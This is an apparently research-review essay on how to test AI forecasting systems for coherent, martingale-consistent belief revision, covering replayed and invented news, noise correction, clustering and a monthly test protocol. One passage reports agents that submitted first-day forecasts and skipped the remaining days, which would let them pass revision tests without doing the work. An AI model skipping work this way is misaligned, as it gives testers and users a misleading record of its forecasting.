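Models look much more coherent when they can see their other answers. When Andrews and Sarkar asked GPT-OSS-120B for all 14 probabilities at once, the profit fell almost to zero. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, found the same effect with questions about world events from ForecastBench. They tested three models on a small sample of 30 sets of related questions, ten for each of three rules. In separate conversations, the models broke almost every rule in more than half of the sets. In a single conversation, Gemini 2.5 Pro broke a rule in 10% of the sets and Gemma 4 in one of the 30.

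Filbry and colleagues conclude that the models can apply the rules of probability but have no set of beliefs that carries over from one conversation to the next. Dragonevskiy suggests how training might contribute to this. Suppose half the writers in the training data assert a claim and half deny it, and the two groups write in slightly different styles. A model that predicts text perfectly might then give the claim a probability of 0.60 when a question resembles one group's style and 0.40 when it resembles the other's. Both numbers are accurate predictions of what such a writer would say. But a user's wording is not evidence about the claim, so the two answers should be equal.

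A tester who wants to know what users will get should ask each question in a separate conversation, since most users ask one question at a time. A developer who wants better forecasts can ask about related events together. However, a low profit in a single conversation may show only that the model made its later answers fit the first one. For example, if the model first gives a nuclear test by 2035 a probability of 0.50 when the evidence supports 0.10, it can still calculate every related probability correctly from that mistaken estimate.

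### Does coherence predict accuracy?

If coherent forecasters are also accurate, a tester could use coherence today to choose between AI systems for forecasting events in 2035. Some correlations between coherence and accuracy are high, including 0.92 and 0.71 for the conditional check and 0.91 across Andrews and Sarkar's models. But general ability could produce them without any direct link, because a more capable model is likely to be better at both arithmetic and forecasting. If coherence and accuracy each had a correlation of 0.8 with general ability and were otherwise unrelated, their correlation with each other would be 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. Over all ten checks together, Paleka and colleagues found lower correlations than this, 0.62 on platform questions and 0.49 on news questions.

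They also compared the same Brier scores with the models' error rates on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, and found correlations of 0.55 and 0.38. The average profit was thus only a slightly better guide to accuracy than an exam unrelated to forecasting. The conditional check was a much better guide than the exam. It was the best of ten checks on the platform questions, where some of its lead may be luck, but the three-event version also did well on both sets. However, the same forecasters, built on just eight models, answered both sets of questions, so the news results are not independent confirmation.

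The negation check did much worse, and its correlation changed sign. This may be because a forecaster can pass it without knowing anything. Someone who always says 50% passes the negation, paraphrase and expected-evidence checks, but fails the conditional one, because 0.50 × 0.50 is not 0.50. The expected-evidence check had weak results, 0.20 and −0.11, which is a reason for caution about replacing months of revisions with an afternoon of conditional questions. The check reveals real mistakes, but on this evidence it can't rank forecasters by accuracy.

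The correlation in the stock-market study has two further explanations. First, some of the models may have seen the returns in training. A model that remembered the outcomes would answer 0 or 1 every time, which would make it both accurate and coherent, but the narrow range of Brier scores suggests that this didn't happen often. Second, incoherence directly raises the Brier score, because the nearest coherent set of probabilities (by squared distance) scores better whatever the outcome. For Mistral Small 3.2, incoherence adds at least 0.1994²/14, or about 0.003, which is a noticeable share of the 0.019 gap between the best and worst models.

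Changing a model's accuracy or coherence and measuring the effect on the other gives better evidence of a link than comparing different models. When Chandak and colleagues trained a model for accuracy, its results on most coherence checks improved, which suggests some link. Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's forecasts to make them more coherent but found no reliable gain in accuracy. A model can also become coherent by becoming overconfident, as Dragonevskiy found with a small model that was almost certain of most of its answers.

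Comparing answers from a single model would also help, because it holds general ability constant. If the model's least coherent answers turned out to be its least accurate, a tester would have a reason to distrust particular forecasts for 2035, even from a system that does well on average. All the correlations so far come from events at most a few months away. Once the benchmark's questions about events up to 2028 resolve, researchers will be able to score the forecasts that GPT-4o made in 2024 and check for the first time whether the correlations hold over several years.

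## How can a usable series of forecasts be collected from an AI system?

Coherence checks need only one day's answers, but the other tests need a revision path, a record of how a forecast changes over time. For a 2035 question, that record takes nine years to complete. A tester can start one now by asking an AI system the same unresolved questions every month. The tester can get one sooner by replaying dated news to a model whose training ended before the news appeared, or by showing a model invented news about the future.

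### Live questions

Live questions give the most trustworthy series of forecasts, because no outcomes exist yet, news arrives at its actual rate, and the tester examines the same system that users rely on. The lead times also suit a test of long-range forecasting, since a question about 2035 is years from its answer.

Live testing is slow, and the tester gets only one attempt. *WorldReasoner* (Chi, Chamoun and colleagues, 2026) points out that live tests are hard to reproduce because the available information changes between runs. If a forecast jumps in March, nobody can later recover the web as it stood then to find out which article caused the jump. The tester therefore has to save every document the system reads, along with the prompt, the model version and the full answer.

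### Replayed news

A tester can run a repeatable experiment by replaying months of past news to an AI system. *FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) gave agents built on five models a day-by-day replay of the period from 24 December 2025 to 28 March 2026. The agents could search 7.1 million stored news articles, and 244,000 more became available as the simulated days passed. They had no access to the live web, where later pages could have revealed the answers. They forecast the answers to 330 questions, such as who would be sworn in as Nepal's next prime minister, and could divide their probability among up to five answers per question. Each day, they could revise any forecast before moving to the next day.

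The final top answer from the best agent, built on GPT 5.5, was correct on 25% of the questions. On a version of the Brier score where 1 is perfect and an agent that makes no forecasts gets 0, the agents built on open-weight models scored below 0. Until the researchers added prompts that encouraged updating, two of these agents, built on DeepSeek and Qwen models, submitted forecasts on the first day and then skipped ahead. Without those prompts, their series of forecasts would have contained no revisions and so would have passed every revision test.

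Replays allow experiments that live questions don't. Goel and colleagues stopped supplying new articles on the first day and let GPT 5.5 keep revising its forecasts. It grew more and more confident without new evidence, and its score ended below 0. Every replay should include a run like this, because when there is no news, the only good reason to revise is that time has passed, and any other change comes from the system itself.

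All of these questions resolved within about three months, so the results are weak evidence about forecasts with long lead times. But a tester could replay the same news and ask about 2035, because the revision tests don't need the outcome. The replay can only cover the period from the end of the model's training data to today. Chi and colleagues give this cutoff as October 2023 for GPT-4o and August 2025 for GPT-5.4. By December 2026, a replay could therefore cover about three years for GPT-4o but only 15 months for GPT-5.4. Older models allow longer replays, but a ministry is less likely to use them.

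Every replay of a period also contains the same history. Replaying it ten times shows how much the answers vary by chance, but not how the system would respond to ten different courses of events.

The choice of questions can also bias a replay. Goel and colleagues wrote theirs from Al Jazeera articles published during the replayed months, so events that happened were more likely to become questions. That is reasonable for comparing agents' skill, but in a revision test it could make rational forecasts appear to rise predictably. The tester should write the questions from articles published before the replay begins.

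The choice of when to ask for forecasts can cause a similar problem. In *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025) built 1,613 pairs of a question and a dated news item, and asked models for a forecast before and after seeing the item. Each pair gives a single revision rather than a series of forecasts. They found the news items by looking for times when human forecasters had posted comments, which leaves out quiet periods. A rational forecast of a nuclear test falls slightly in quiet months and rises on bad news, so a record of only eventful moments would show most of the rises and few of the falls.

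### Invented news

With invented news, a tester can collect a series of forecasts running to 2035 in an afternoon. The invented news can also include rare events that may not occur in the real news, such as a country's withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

*One Fabrication Is Enough* (2026) reports that forecasting models change their forecasts in response to an invented article and don't check whether it is genuine unless asked. When asked whether single passages were fabricated, four models flagged 92–100% of the invented ones, but also 20–68% of the genuine ones. The models can't verify events after their training cutoff, so they have difficulty telling real news from invented news.

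The harder problem is deciding how often each kind of news should appear. In the inspection example, the system expects inspectors to find weapons work a quarter of the time. If the tester writes that story in half of the runs, the average forecast rises even though every revision is correct. An average rise after real news would be evidence of a mistake, but this one only reflects what the tester chose to write.

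One solution is to draw the news from the system's own beliefs. The tester asks the system how likely each possible report is, picks one at random with those probabilities, shows it to the system and asks for a new forecast. Repeating this produces a series of forecasts whose revisions should average zero. This extends the expected-evidence check from one step to many and uses actual updates instead of predicted ones. However, a system that is wrong about how often inspectors find weapons can still pass. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) takes a related approach, testing the martingale property on a history that the model itself generated.

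Invented news can also test how the system reacts to news without assuming how often such news would occur. For example, if the order of two reports carries no information, the final forecast should be the same whichever one the system reads first.

### Keeping earlier information available

The martingale rule requires each forecast to be based on all the information behind the earlier ones. An AI system can break this requirement by losing a month's reading. Suppose that in January it finds a report of secret uranium enrichment and raises its forecast from 0.20 to 0.40. By February the developer has cleared the conversation and the search tool ranks newer articles first, so the system no longer sees the report and its forecast returns to 0.20. Each forecast may be right given the documents behind it, but the revisions of +0.20 and −0.20 look like overreaction in the Nordhaus regression.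 They also add 0.08 to movement with no net change in uncertainty.

If the AI system missed the report in both months, this problem would not arise. Augenblick and Rabin note that a forecaster who never sees a piece of evidence still satisfies their equality between movement and uncertainty reduction. The equality fails when the forecaster uses evidence and later loses it.

Written notes can preserve some of the information. In one version of FutureSim, the agents lost their conversation after every simulated day but could keep notes. All three models tested without notes did worse than with them. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes an agent that carries forward its latest probability and written summaries of the evidence. Summaries leave out some of the evidence, so saving the documents themselves is safer.

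Showing a system its old conclusions can also make it revise too little. Goel and colleagues saw agents treat their own earlier notes as established facts. When the researchers started every agent from the forecasts of the weakest one, even the strong agents failed to reach a score of 0 by the end. A tester can avoid this anchoring by giving the system all the earlier documents but hiding its earlier probabilities. The information sets remain nested, because the system based those probabilities only on the documents. If the product shows the model its last forecast, the tester should also run the test that way, since those are the forecasts users get.

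Replacing the model is hard to avoid, because a model in use today will probably be out of service by 2035. Suppose the old version gives 0.30 in January and the new one gives 0.24 in February. To find out why the forecast fell, the developer runs both versions on the same day in February with the same documents. If the old version gives 0.33, the news raised the forecast by 0.03 and the change of model lowered it by 0.09. The tester then ends the old series at 0.33, starts a new one at 0.24, and tests only the revisions within each series. Running the new version on January's documents would be less reliable, because its training data may include later news.

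The same-day comparison also tests the forecasts without needing outcomes. Two forecasters with different information can disagree about single events, but if both are right given what they know, their average probabilities over many events should match. If the new version's forecasts for 200 varied events average nine percentage points lower than the old version's, at least one version is probably biased.

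The developer should make the same comparison before changing the prompt or the search tool. Some changes happen without notice. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) lists silent model updates among the reasons the same prompt can produce different answers at different times. To detect unannounced changes, the tester can repeat January's questions every month with January's documents and January's date. If the average answer shifts by more than chance would explain, the system has changed. As a second control, the tester can store an open-weight model, which nobody else can alter, and run it alongside the commercial one.

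### Random variation between answers

Even an unchanged system gives different answers to the same question. If each stated probability equals the system's average answer plus an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.03, each revision includes the new error minus the old one. This raises the revision's expected square by 2 × 0.03² = 0.0018. Over 24 monthly revisions, the noise adds about 0.043 to expected movement, which is the expected sum of the squared revisions.

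A rational forecast that starts at 0.20 has an expected movement of 0.16 over its whole path. Two years of noise would add about 0.043, more than a quarter of that amount. The distortion is proportionally larger for distant events. If uncertainty about an event in 2035 falls by only 0.02 in those two years, measured movement will be 0.063, about three times what it should be.

Noise also lowers the slopes in the regressions. An error that makes today's forecast too high makes the next revision too low, so high forecasts appear to fall and low ones to rise. In a regression of revisions on earlier forecasts, like the one in *Martingale Score*, a rational forecaster's slope becomes −σ²/(V + σ²) instead of zero, where σ² is the variance of the noise and V is the variance of the noise-free forecasts across questions.

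In the Nordhaus regression, if b is the true slope and v the variance of the noise-free revisions, the measured slope is

(bv − σ²)/(v + 2σ²).

Suppose a system smooths its forecasts, so that its noise-free revisions have a slope b of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.042. Their variance v is then 0.0018, and bv is 0.0009, which equals the variance of the noise. The smoothing and the noise cancel, so the measured slope is zero. The system passes the test even though each month it closes only half of the gap between its last forecast and the one the evidence supports.

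In *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026) checked such effects with a simulated agent that updated perfectly. They added as much noise as they had found when measuring language models' beliefs about chemistry and protein experiments. The perfect agent then seemed to overreact, with a slope of −0.035 and excess movement of 0.024 per step. After they corrected for the noise, neither figure differed significantly from zero.

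The amount of noise depends on the task. *CFOs Meet LLMs* (2026) made 6,075 forecasts three times each and found that about 96% of the variance came from differences between cases rather than between repeated answers. Even that little noise can obscure revisions, which are much smaller than differences between cases. If forecasts on different questions have a standard deviation of 0.15, noise of 0.03 accounts for only 4% of the total variance but can be as large as a month's real revision. Agents that work in many steps may vary more. In *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026), differences between runs on identical data accounted for 26% to 46% of the variance in three models' yes/no conclusions under the same conditions.

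The simplest remedy is to ask several times and average the answers. With ten independent answers, the noise falls to about 0.0095 and adds only 0.004 to movement over 24 steps. All ten should use the same documents, because averaging forecasts from separate searches can make the average look slow to respond to new information. *A validity-guided workflow* warns that repeat tests remain necessary even when the model's temperature, which controls its randomness, is set to zero.

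The tester can remove the remaining noise, on average, by splitting the ten answers into two groups of five. The tester then multiplies the revision in one group's average by the same revision in the other's, instead of squaring each revision. The two groups' errors are independent, so the expected product equals the square of the noise-free revision. To estimate the Nordhaus slope, the tester takes the covariance between this month's revision in group one and last month's in group two, and divides it by the covariance between the two groups' measurements of last month's revision. Economists call the second measurement an instrumental variable. It works because it is correlated with the noise-free revision but not with the first measurement's error.

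If the record contains only one answer per date, an older forecast can serve as the instrument. Akke and colleagues estimate the slope of the next revision on the current forecast as

Cov(pₜ₊₁ − pₜ, pₜ₋₁) / Cov(pₜ, pₜ₋₁).

The error in pₜ₋₁ appears in neither pₜ nor pₜ₊₁, so it doesn't bias the result. That no longer holds if errors persist, for example because the system sees its last answer and stays close to it. To correct movement for noise, Akke and colleagues estimate the noise from how often successive revisions reverse each other. But a system that overreacts and corrects itself a month later also produces reversals, so the correction could remove a real mistake from the measurement. Estimating the noise from repeated answers avoids this problem.

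It is best to report movement both with and without the correction for noise, because a user who asks only once gets a forecast that includes the noise. Augenblick and Rabin also argue that large random changes in a forecaster's beliefs may themselves be a failure of rationality.

### Questions that drop out

Testers often follow only the questions that are still open, which makes rational forecasts look biased. Suppose a system forecasts whether an event will happen within ten years, and the event has a 5% chance of happening each year. The right forecast at the start is 1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 0.401. After a year without the event, nine years remain and the right forecast is 1 − 0.95⁹ = 0.370. The forecast on every open question has therefore fallen by 0.031, as if the system always started too high. If testers also include the 5% of cases in which the event happened, and count each as a forecast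 of 1, the average is still 0.401.

| After one year | Share of cases | Forecast | Movement | Uncertainty reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event has happened | 5% | 1 | 0.3585 | 0.2403 |
| Event has not happened | 95% | 0.370 | 0.0010 | 0.0072 |
| All cases | 100% | 0.401 | 0.0189 | 0.0189 |

Forecasts on the open questions alone would also fail the movement test, because they moved only about a seventh as much as uncertainty fell. The tester can fix this by recording a forecast of 1 for each event that has happened and keeping it in the data. The tester also needs enough questions that some of the events are likely to happen. With 20 independent questions of this kind, there is a 36% chance that none of the events happens in the first year.

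A rule against unnecessary updates can also prevent necessary ones. In one version of FutureSim, agents were prompted to change a forecast only if they found specific new evidence. This reduces noise, but when a question has a deadline, a year without the event is evidence too. A system that applied the rule literally would still give 0.401 after five such years, instead of the correct 0.226.

### Questions that share news

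Shared news can greatly reduce the number of independent results. Suppose 200 questions form 20 groups of ten, and excess movement has a correlation of 0.3 between questions in the same group. The variance of the average is then 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7 times as large as it would be for independent questions. The 200 questions provide only as much information as about 54 independent ones, and a test statistic of 3 calculated by assuming independence falls to about 1.6 after correction.

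Clustered standard errors allow for this. The tester subtracts the overall mean from each revision's excess movement, adds up the results within each cluster and squares each cluster's total. The tester then adds up the squares, takes the square root and divides it by the number of revisions to get the standard error.

Months make good clusters for these tests. If a single rational forecaster has the same information on every question, its excess movement in different months is uncorrelated, even between related questions, so the tester doesn't have to guess which questions share news. But two years provide only 24 clusters, which is few for a reliable standard error, and noise in the answers can make neighbouring months correlated. The calculation is therefore worth repeating with questions clustered by subject.

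Some published error ranges are probably too narrow for this reason. Goel and colleagues calculated theirs by repeatedly drawing random samples of questions and runs. This method treats the questions as independent, but 78 of the 330 were about conflict and war in the same three months. Akke and colleagues took a stricter approach. They collected about 40,000 reasoning records from seven data sets and treated seven as the effective sample size.

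To compare two versions of a system, the tester should subtract one version's result from the other's on each question, which removes much of the effect of news that affects both. *MARO* (2026), an evaluation of AI answers about Korean policy reports, combines these paired differences with clustered standard errors.

### A protocol for monthly forecasts

1. Write at least 100 questions on varied subjects, and fix their wording and resolution rules before collecting any forecasts.
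2. Try the whole procedure on replayed news first, including one run with no new articles.
3. Each month, search once per question and add the new documents to those saved from earlier months.
4. Ask each question ten times in separate conversations, without showing earlier probabilities, and store the answers in two groups of five.
5. Repeat the first month's questions with the first month's documents and date, to detect silent changes.
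6. Before changing the model, prompt or search tool, run the old and new versions on the same day and start a new path.
7. When an event happens or its deadline passes, record 1 or 0 and keep the question in the data.
8. Choose the tests, subgroups and clusters in advance, and report the results with and without the noise correction.

With 100 questions, steps 4 and 5 require up to 2,000 answers a month.

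## What have the revision tests shown about language models?

A language model's probability for a nuclear test by 2035 can change while the model reasons about the question, when it reads a new inspection report, or as it continues a history it is making up. Researchers have tested all three kinds of change, but only changes in response to new reports resemble what a ministry would see in nine years of monthly forecasts.

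### Drift during reasoning

*Martingale Score*, from December 2025, covers six models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Maverick. The researchers gave them forecasting questions from Metaculus and the betting site Polymarket, contested opinions from a Reddit forum, and machine-learning conference submissions to accept or reject. Each model either reasoned step by step (chain of thought) or debated with a copy of itself.

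GPT-4o also acted as a judge. It read the reasoning and gave its own probability, as an outside observer, at each step. The researchers then estimated

Δb = β₀ + β₁b + e,

where b is the probability before a step, Δb is the change during that step and e is the part of the change that b does not explain. A rational reasoner's slope β₁ is zero, and the researchers call a positive slope belief entrenchment.

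The slope was positive in 51 of the 54 chain-of-thought settings. It averaged 0.037 per step for forecasting, 0.086 for conference papers and 0.103 for opinions. Even a slope of 0.037 adds up over a long chain of reasoning. If probabilities drift away from 0.50, their distance from it grows by 3.7% per step. After ten steps the distance has grown by 44%, so a probability of 0.70 has become 0.79.

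The forecasting average includes runs in which the researchers told the model to argue only for its existing belief. For each of the three instructions they used, the table gives the average of the published slopes over the six models and the number of slopes that differed significantly from zero.

| Instruction to the model | Chain of thought | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.031 (5 of 6) | −0.014 (0 of 6) |
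| Consider that you may be wrong | 0.018 (4 of 6) | −0.008 (0 of 6) |
| Argue only for your existing belief | 0.062 (6 of 6) | −0.009 (0 of 6) |

None of the 18 debate results in forecasting was significant, and 12 of them were negative. This doesn't prove that debate prevents drift, because the tests could easily have missed a slope of 0.037. Even a debate slope of −0.093 wasn't significant.

A positive slope also doesn't show whether the model was wrong before it reasoned or afterwards. Suppose the right probabilities for two events are 0.30 and 0.70. A model that starts at 0.40 and 0.60 and moves to the right probabilities after reasoning has a positive slope, even though the reasoning improved its forecasts. The researchers needed outcomes to find out whether drift makes forecasts worse.

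In forecasting, settings with more drift, measured by the size of the slope, had worse Brier scores. Always answering 50% gives a score of 0.25. With chain of thought, a slope of zero corresponded to a score just under 0.25, and a slope of 0.04 corresponded to a worse score, above 0.25. The relation remained after controlling for the model, the instruction and the reasoning technique.

The researchers conclude that drift harms accuracy, but their evidence is a correlation across settings that use the same six models, none of which forecast well. They found no link between drift and accuracy for conference papers, which they attribute to noise in acceptance decisions. Reasoning also moved the models' probabilities slightly closer to the truth on average, except when the models were told to argue for one side.

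The judge is another possible weakness. Its probabilities had correlations of 0.72 to 0.88 with those of three other models and two people, although the people rated only about 20 problems each. Random errors in the judge's probabilities can't explain the positive slopes, because such errors push the slope below zero. But the judge was given all the steps at once and told to base each probability only on the steps up to that point. If later steps still influenced its earlier probabilities, even rational reasoning would show a positive slope.

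Suppose two chains of reasoning start at 0.50, and one ends at 0.70 and the other at 0.30. If the judge's first reading includes a tenth of the later change, it records starting points of 0.52 and 0.48. The higher recorded start then comes before a rise and the lower one before a fall. Language models are bad at ignoring what they know, as the backtests with pretended dates showed. Giving the judge one step at a time would remove the doubt about whether later steps affected its earlier readings.

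The models received no new outside evidence while they reasoned, so the results are limited evidence of how they react to news. They do suggest that reasoning may make a single forecast too extreme. There is little evidence about 2035, and a probability shouldn't move close to 0 or 1 just because a model thinks about it for longer. A tester can check for this by asking for a probability before and after the reasoning on the same day. Monthly revisions might not reveal the problem, because if reasoning moves every month's forecast away from 0.50 by the same factor, the revisions get larger but remain unpredictable.

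All six models are now old. DeepSeek R1, the only one designed for long reasoning, drifted significantly less than the others. Most current models have similar training to R1, so they may drift less too. But the problem probably persists, because the more recent GPT 5.5 also grew more confident as it kept revising its forecasts in the FutureSim replay without new articles.

### Forecasts before and after a news item

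Yuan and colleagues tested six open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, three of them trained for reasoning. For each of 1,613 pairs of a question and a news item, they judged each model's revision by comparing it with the change in the human community forecast on Metaculus over the same period.

A model's revision counted as a match if its forecast and the community's both rose, both fell or both stayed the same. The best model matched the community in 35% of cases and the worst in 22%, while random guessing among the three options would match in 33%. When the researchers asked one model directly whether the news should raise, lower or not change the forecast, its match rate rose from 34% to 49%.

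Yuan and colleagues conclude that the models react far too little to news, but their measurements make this hard to judge. The models answered on a scale from 1 to 10, so they couldn't revise by less than about ten percentage points. The community forecast could move by a single point, and the study counted even the smallest move as a change. A model that correctly judged that a news item should move the forecast by two points had to leave its answer unchanged, and the study counted this as a mistake.

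The sizes of the revisions are also hard to compare, because the researchers rescaled the community's forecasts in a way that turns 100% into 73%. The community forecast combines many people's forecasts, which can make it slow to respond, so a model that agrees with it isn't necessarily rational.

The result on accumulated news is more useful for monthly forecasting. In the main test, the models received only one headline, while the community could follow all the news since the question opened. To make the comparison fairer, the researchers gave the three reasoning models every news item in date order. Agreement with the community fell from 35% to 32% for one model and from 34% to 30% for another, and hardly changed for the smallest, although the extra news should have improved the forecasts.

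When given more news, the models were more likely to change their forecasts when the community had not changed its own. When asked for a direction, one model wrongly answered "up" in 278 such cases, compared with 221 when it was given only the latest item. The researchers suggest that the models gave old and new items equal weight, or that the longer text distracted them. For example, a third article about the same uranium plant should add very little to the first two, but a model may treat it as new evidence. Including the community's forecast in the prompt didn't help either.

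### More articles, higher forecasts

The number of articles can also push forecasts in one direction. *The Corroboration Illusion* (Lu and Zhang, 2026) is mainly about how fabricated articles affect AI forecasters, but its runs with genuine news include a simple test of the martingale rule. Lu and Zhang used 500 ForecastBench questions and three forecasters running on open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

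One forecaster's average probability rose from 0.33 without articles to 0.49 with them on the same questions. Under the martingale rule, news should leave the average about where it was, so a rise of 0.16 over 500 questions is evidence of a mistake even before the outcomes are known. Only 15% of the events happened, so the articles made the average forecast worse.

The forecasts also rose with the number of articles, from an average of 0.20 with none to 0.46 with three to five. Part of the rise could be legitimate, since the press may write more about events that are likely to happen. But Lu and Zhang added five balanced articles to each question as a control, and the average forecast still rose by 0.03 to 0.07, depending on the forecaster. Rerunning one forecaster with different random numbers changed its answers by 0.06 on average, but such changes go in both directions and largely cancel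 out over 500 questions.

If a tester builds a monthly series of forecasts for 2035 by saving every document and adding new ones each month, the forecast might rise simply because the number of articles grows. This would produce a positive average revision. To measure the effect, the tester can run a control that adds balanced articles instead of the month's real news. Changing how the system reads the articles may also help. When Lu and Zhang's forecaster made a separate forecast from each article and took the median, its Brier score improved from 0.250 to 0.222.

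The models in both news studies had at most 8 billion parameters, making them far smaller than the systems a ministry would probably use. The problems found in these models are worth checking for in larger systems, but it is unknown how severe they would be there.

### Coin flips with a known right answer

When a model and a crowd disagree about a news item, either could be wrong. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *BayesBench*, avoided this problem with tasks for which they could calculate the right answer. In one, a model saw 100 flips of a biased coin, one at a time, and predicted the next flip after each. If every possible bias is equally likely at the start, the right probability of heads after h heads in t flips is

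(h + 1)/(t + 2).

After eight heads in ten flips, for example, it is 9/12, or 0.75.

The seven models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, usually revised their probabilities in the right direction but by the wrong amount. The smaller models often stayed too close to 0.50, while the larger ones often went too far towards 0 or 1. So Yuan and colleagues' finding that small models react too little may not apply to large ones.

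The evidence that large models overreact is less clear than it looks. The researchers asked each model to predict the next flip and used the probability it assigned to the answer "heads" as its belief. But if a coin lands heads 75% of the time, the best way to predict single flips is to answer "heads" every time. A model that does this will assign "heads" a probability near 1, even if it has estimated the bias correctly. Asking the model to state the probability of heads in words would distinguish overreaction from this strategy.

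*Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026) also reports differences by model size, in an experiment where models forecast the next values of simulated series of numbers. The smaller models made errors like those of human participants, and the larger ones were generally more rational. Together, the two studies don't support a general rule that larger models overreact.

The format of the evidence also affected the smaller models' forecasts, which changed visibly when Samanta and colleagues put the whole sequence of flips in a single prompt instead of revealing one flip per turn. A tester collecting monthly forecasts should therefore keep the format fixed, because a change caused by switching from a running conversation to a single long prompt could be mistaken for a reaction to news.

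In another task, the models saw a person's film ratings, worked out which of four types of viewer the person was, and predicted the rating of one more film. Larger models were better at identifying the type, but this didn't reliably improve their predictions. Similarly, a system forecasting political events might correctly infer from several reports that a government is hiding a weapons programme and still give the wrong probability of a nuclear test.

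### Overreaction to laboratory results

The best evidence on more recent models comes from chemistry and biology. In September 2026, Akke and colleagues published a study in which GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and three other models planned experiments over ten rounds. In one task, the models had to find the combination of ingredients, temperature and concentration that gave a chemical reaction its highest yield. They chose a few combinations in each round, received the results and chose again.

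A judge model, GPT-5-mini, read the reasoning and estimated the probability that the tested model assigned to each option being part of the best combination. The researchers collected 13,484 such records from six data sets. They applied the regression from *Martingale Score* and the movement test, which compares the squared revisions with the fall in uncertainty.

Noise in the judge's estimates would make even the simulated perfect agent described earlier seem to overreact. After the researchers corrected for this noise, that agent's slope was +0.002 and its excess movement was −0.001 per step, both close to the right value of zero. The real models still overreacted after the same correction, with negative slopes and positive excess movement at every step, although the paper gives these values only in charts. The pattern was the same whether the prompt named the chemicals, replaced the names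 with labels or disguised the task as a choice among things such as cars, animals and trees. The first results moved the models' beliefs about three times as much as later ones.

The researchers also inferred beliefs from the options that the models chose to test, and again found overreaction. But a model may test an option to learn about it, as a chemist might try a new ingredient, without believing that it is the best. A model that did so each round would appear to keep changing its beliefs. The judge could also mistake a plan to explore in the next round for a change in belief. Exploration probably doesn't explain the whole effect, because the models explored very little and mostly chose combinations close to those already tested.

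The judge's estimates also predicted poorly which options were good, with Brier scores around 0.30, worse than the no-skill baseline. Akke and colleagues couldn't tell whether the overconfidence came from the models or the judge. If the judge's estimates moved too much in response to the enthusiasm in each round, they could show overreaction that the models didn't have. Asking the models directly for probabilities would be a useful check.

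Both these findings and the positive slopes in *Martingale Score* can be right, despite the apparent contradiction, because the two studies measured different things. A model may grow more confident in its first answer when it reasons without new evidence, but abandon that answer too quickly when new results arrive. Akke and colleagues argue that models rely too heavily on whatever information is in their context. This could explain both patterns, since a model has only its own arguments to rely on when it gets no new data.

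In forecasts for 2035, as in these experiments, the model starts with a lot of background knowledge and then receives weak, noisy evidence. The results are therefore a reason to expect models to overreact to monthly news, as people in experiments overreacted to weak signals. However, the size of the error could be quite different, because a measured yield is much easier to interpret than a minister's speech, and ten rounds of experiments end long before a political forecast would resolve.

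### Histories that the model writes itself

In an earlier study, *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) gave models the results of 50 coin flips and had them generate the next 25 or 100. Flips that a model makes up contain no information about the real coin, so, averaged over many continuations, the last generated flip should be as likely to come up heads as the first.

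Over 25 coin flips, most models stayed within the range that a correct statistical model would produce, with GPT-4 as the main exception. Over 100 flips, the models went outside that range more often. Falck and colleagues found clearer violations when the data were numbers from a bell curve or short descriptions of patients' symptoms and diagnoses. The researchers suspect that training to follow instructions made GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 worse at the coin task than the older GPT-3.

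The practical danger is that a model can seem to learn from data it generated itself. Falck and colleagues give the example of a drug company that has results for 50 of the 100 patients in a trial and asks a model to fill in the rest. If the model's predictions drift as it generates more results, the drug may look better or worse for no medical reason.

Long histories are riskier because small errors accumulate. If the model has a 1% chance of going wrong at each step, the chance of at least one error is 22% over 25 steps and 63% over 100. A simulated history with one news report a month until the end of 2035 would have 108 steps. If the forecasts drift, the model may have updated correctly on each report but written an unrealistic series. It is safer to use many short histories, and to compare the reports the model writes at each step with the probabilities it had assigned to them beforehand.

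A model that passed this test would also show how uncertain its forecasts are. *From Drift to Coherence* explains that beliefs with the martingale property settle on a limit as the model generates more answers. The more these limits differ from one generated history to the next, the more room the model's present forecast leaves for learning. Limits that are all close together imply that little remains to be learned, which would be suspicious for most political questions about 2035.

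### No test yet on questions years ahead

A search of recent preprints found no revision test of models released in 2026 that used questions about events years ahead. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (August 2026) treats evaluation against outcomes as the common standard for AI forecasters. The study by Yuan and colleagues is the closest in subject, since one of its example questions is whether the US Senate will weaken its filibuster rule before January 2029. But it compared models with people instead of testing the martingale rule, and the models were small and are now old.

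Cost is unlikely to be the obstacle. The researchers behind *Martingale Score* spent $1,500 on their whole study, and Akke and colleagues spent about $2,400. A year of monthly forecasts on 100 questions would also provide a reasonably precise estimate. If the forecasts have a standard deviation of 0.25 across questions and the revisions one of 0.03, the standard error of the slope is about

0.03/(0.25 × √1,200) = 0.0035.

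Even if shared news tripled this to about 0.01, a monthly slope of 0.037 would stand out.

A slope of −0.01 would not be detected in the first year, although it would matter a great deal for forecasts about 2035. At that rate, a forecast would be expected to lose about two thirds of its distance from the average over 108 months. A tester who finds no significant slope in the first year should therefore report how large a slope the data could have missed, and repeat the test with forecasts made at least a year apart.

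## Which forecasting errors pass these tests?

A slope of zero may mean that a system updates well, that the tester has too little data, or that the system is making a mistake the tests can't detect.

### Useless forecasters that pass

The simplest case is a system that never changes its forecasts and so passes the tests on revisions. Movement and uncertainty reduction are both zero, so they match. Its late forecasts equal its early ones, so regressing the late forecasts on the early ones gives a slope of 1. It also passes the lead-time rule, which only requires that the variance of the forecasts not fall over time, though a tester might wonder why two years of news haven't spread them out.

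The tests do catch this system if some events happen early. In the earlier ten-year questions, the event has a 5% chance each year, and the right forecast at the start is 0.401. After a year, 5% of the events have happened and count as 1, while the system still gives 0.401 to the rest. The average has therefore risen to 0.431, and with about 76 independent questions that rise would be two standard errors. The average doesn't rise this way on questions that can only be decided on the last day, such as which party will govern a country on 31 December 2035.

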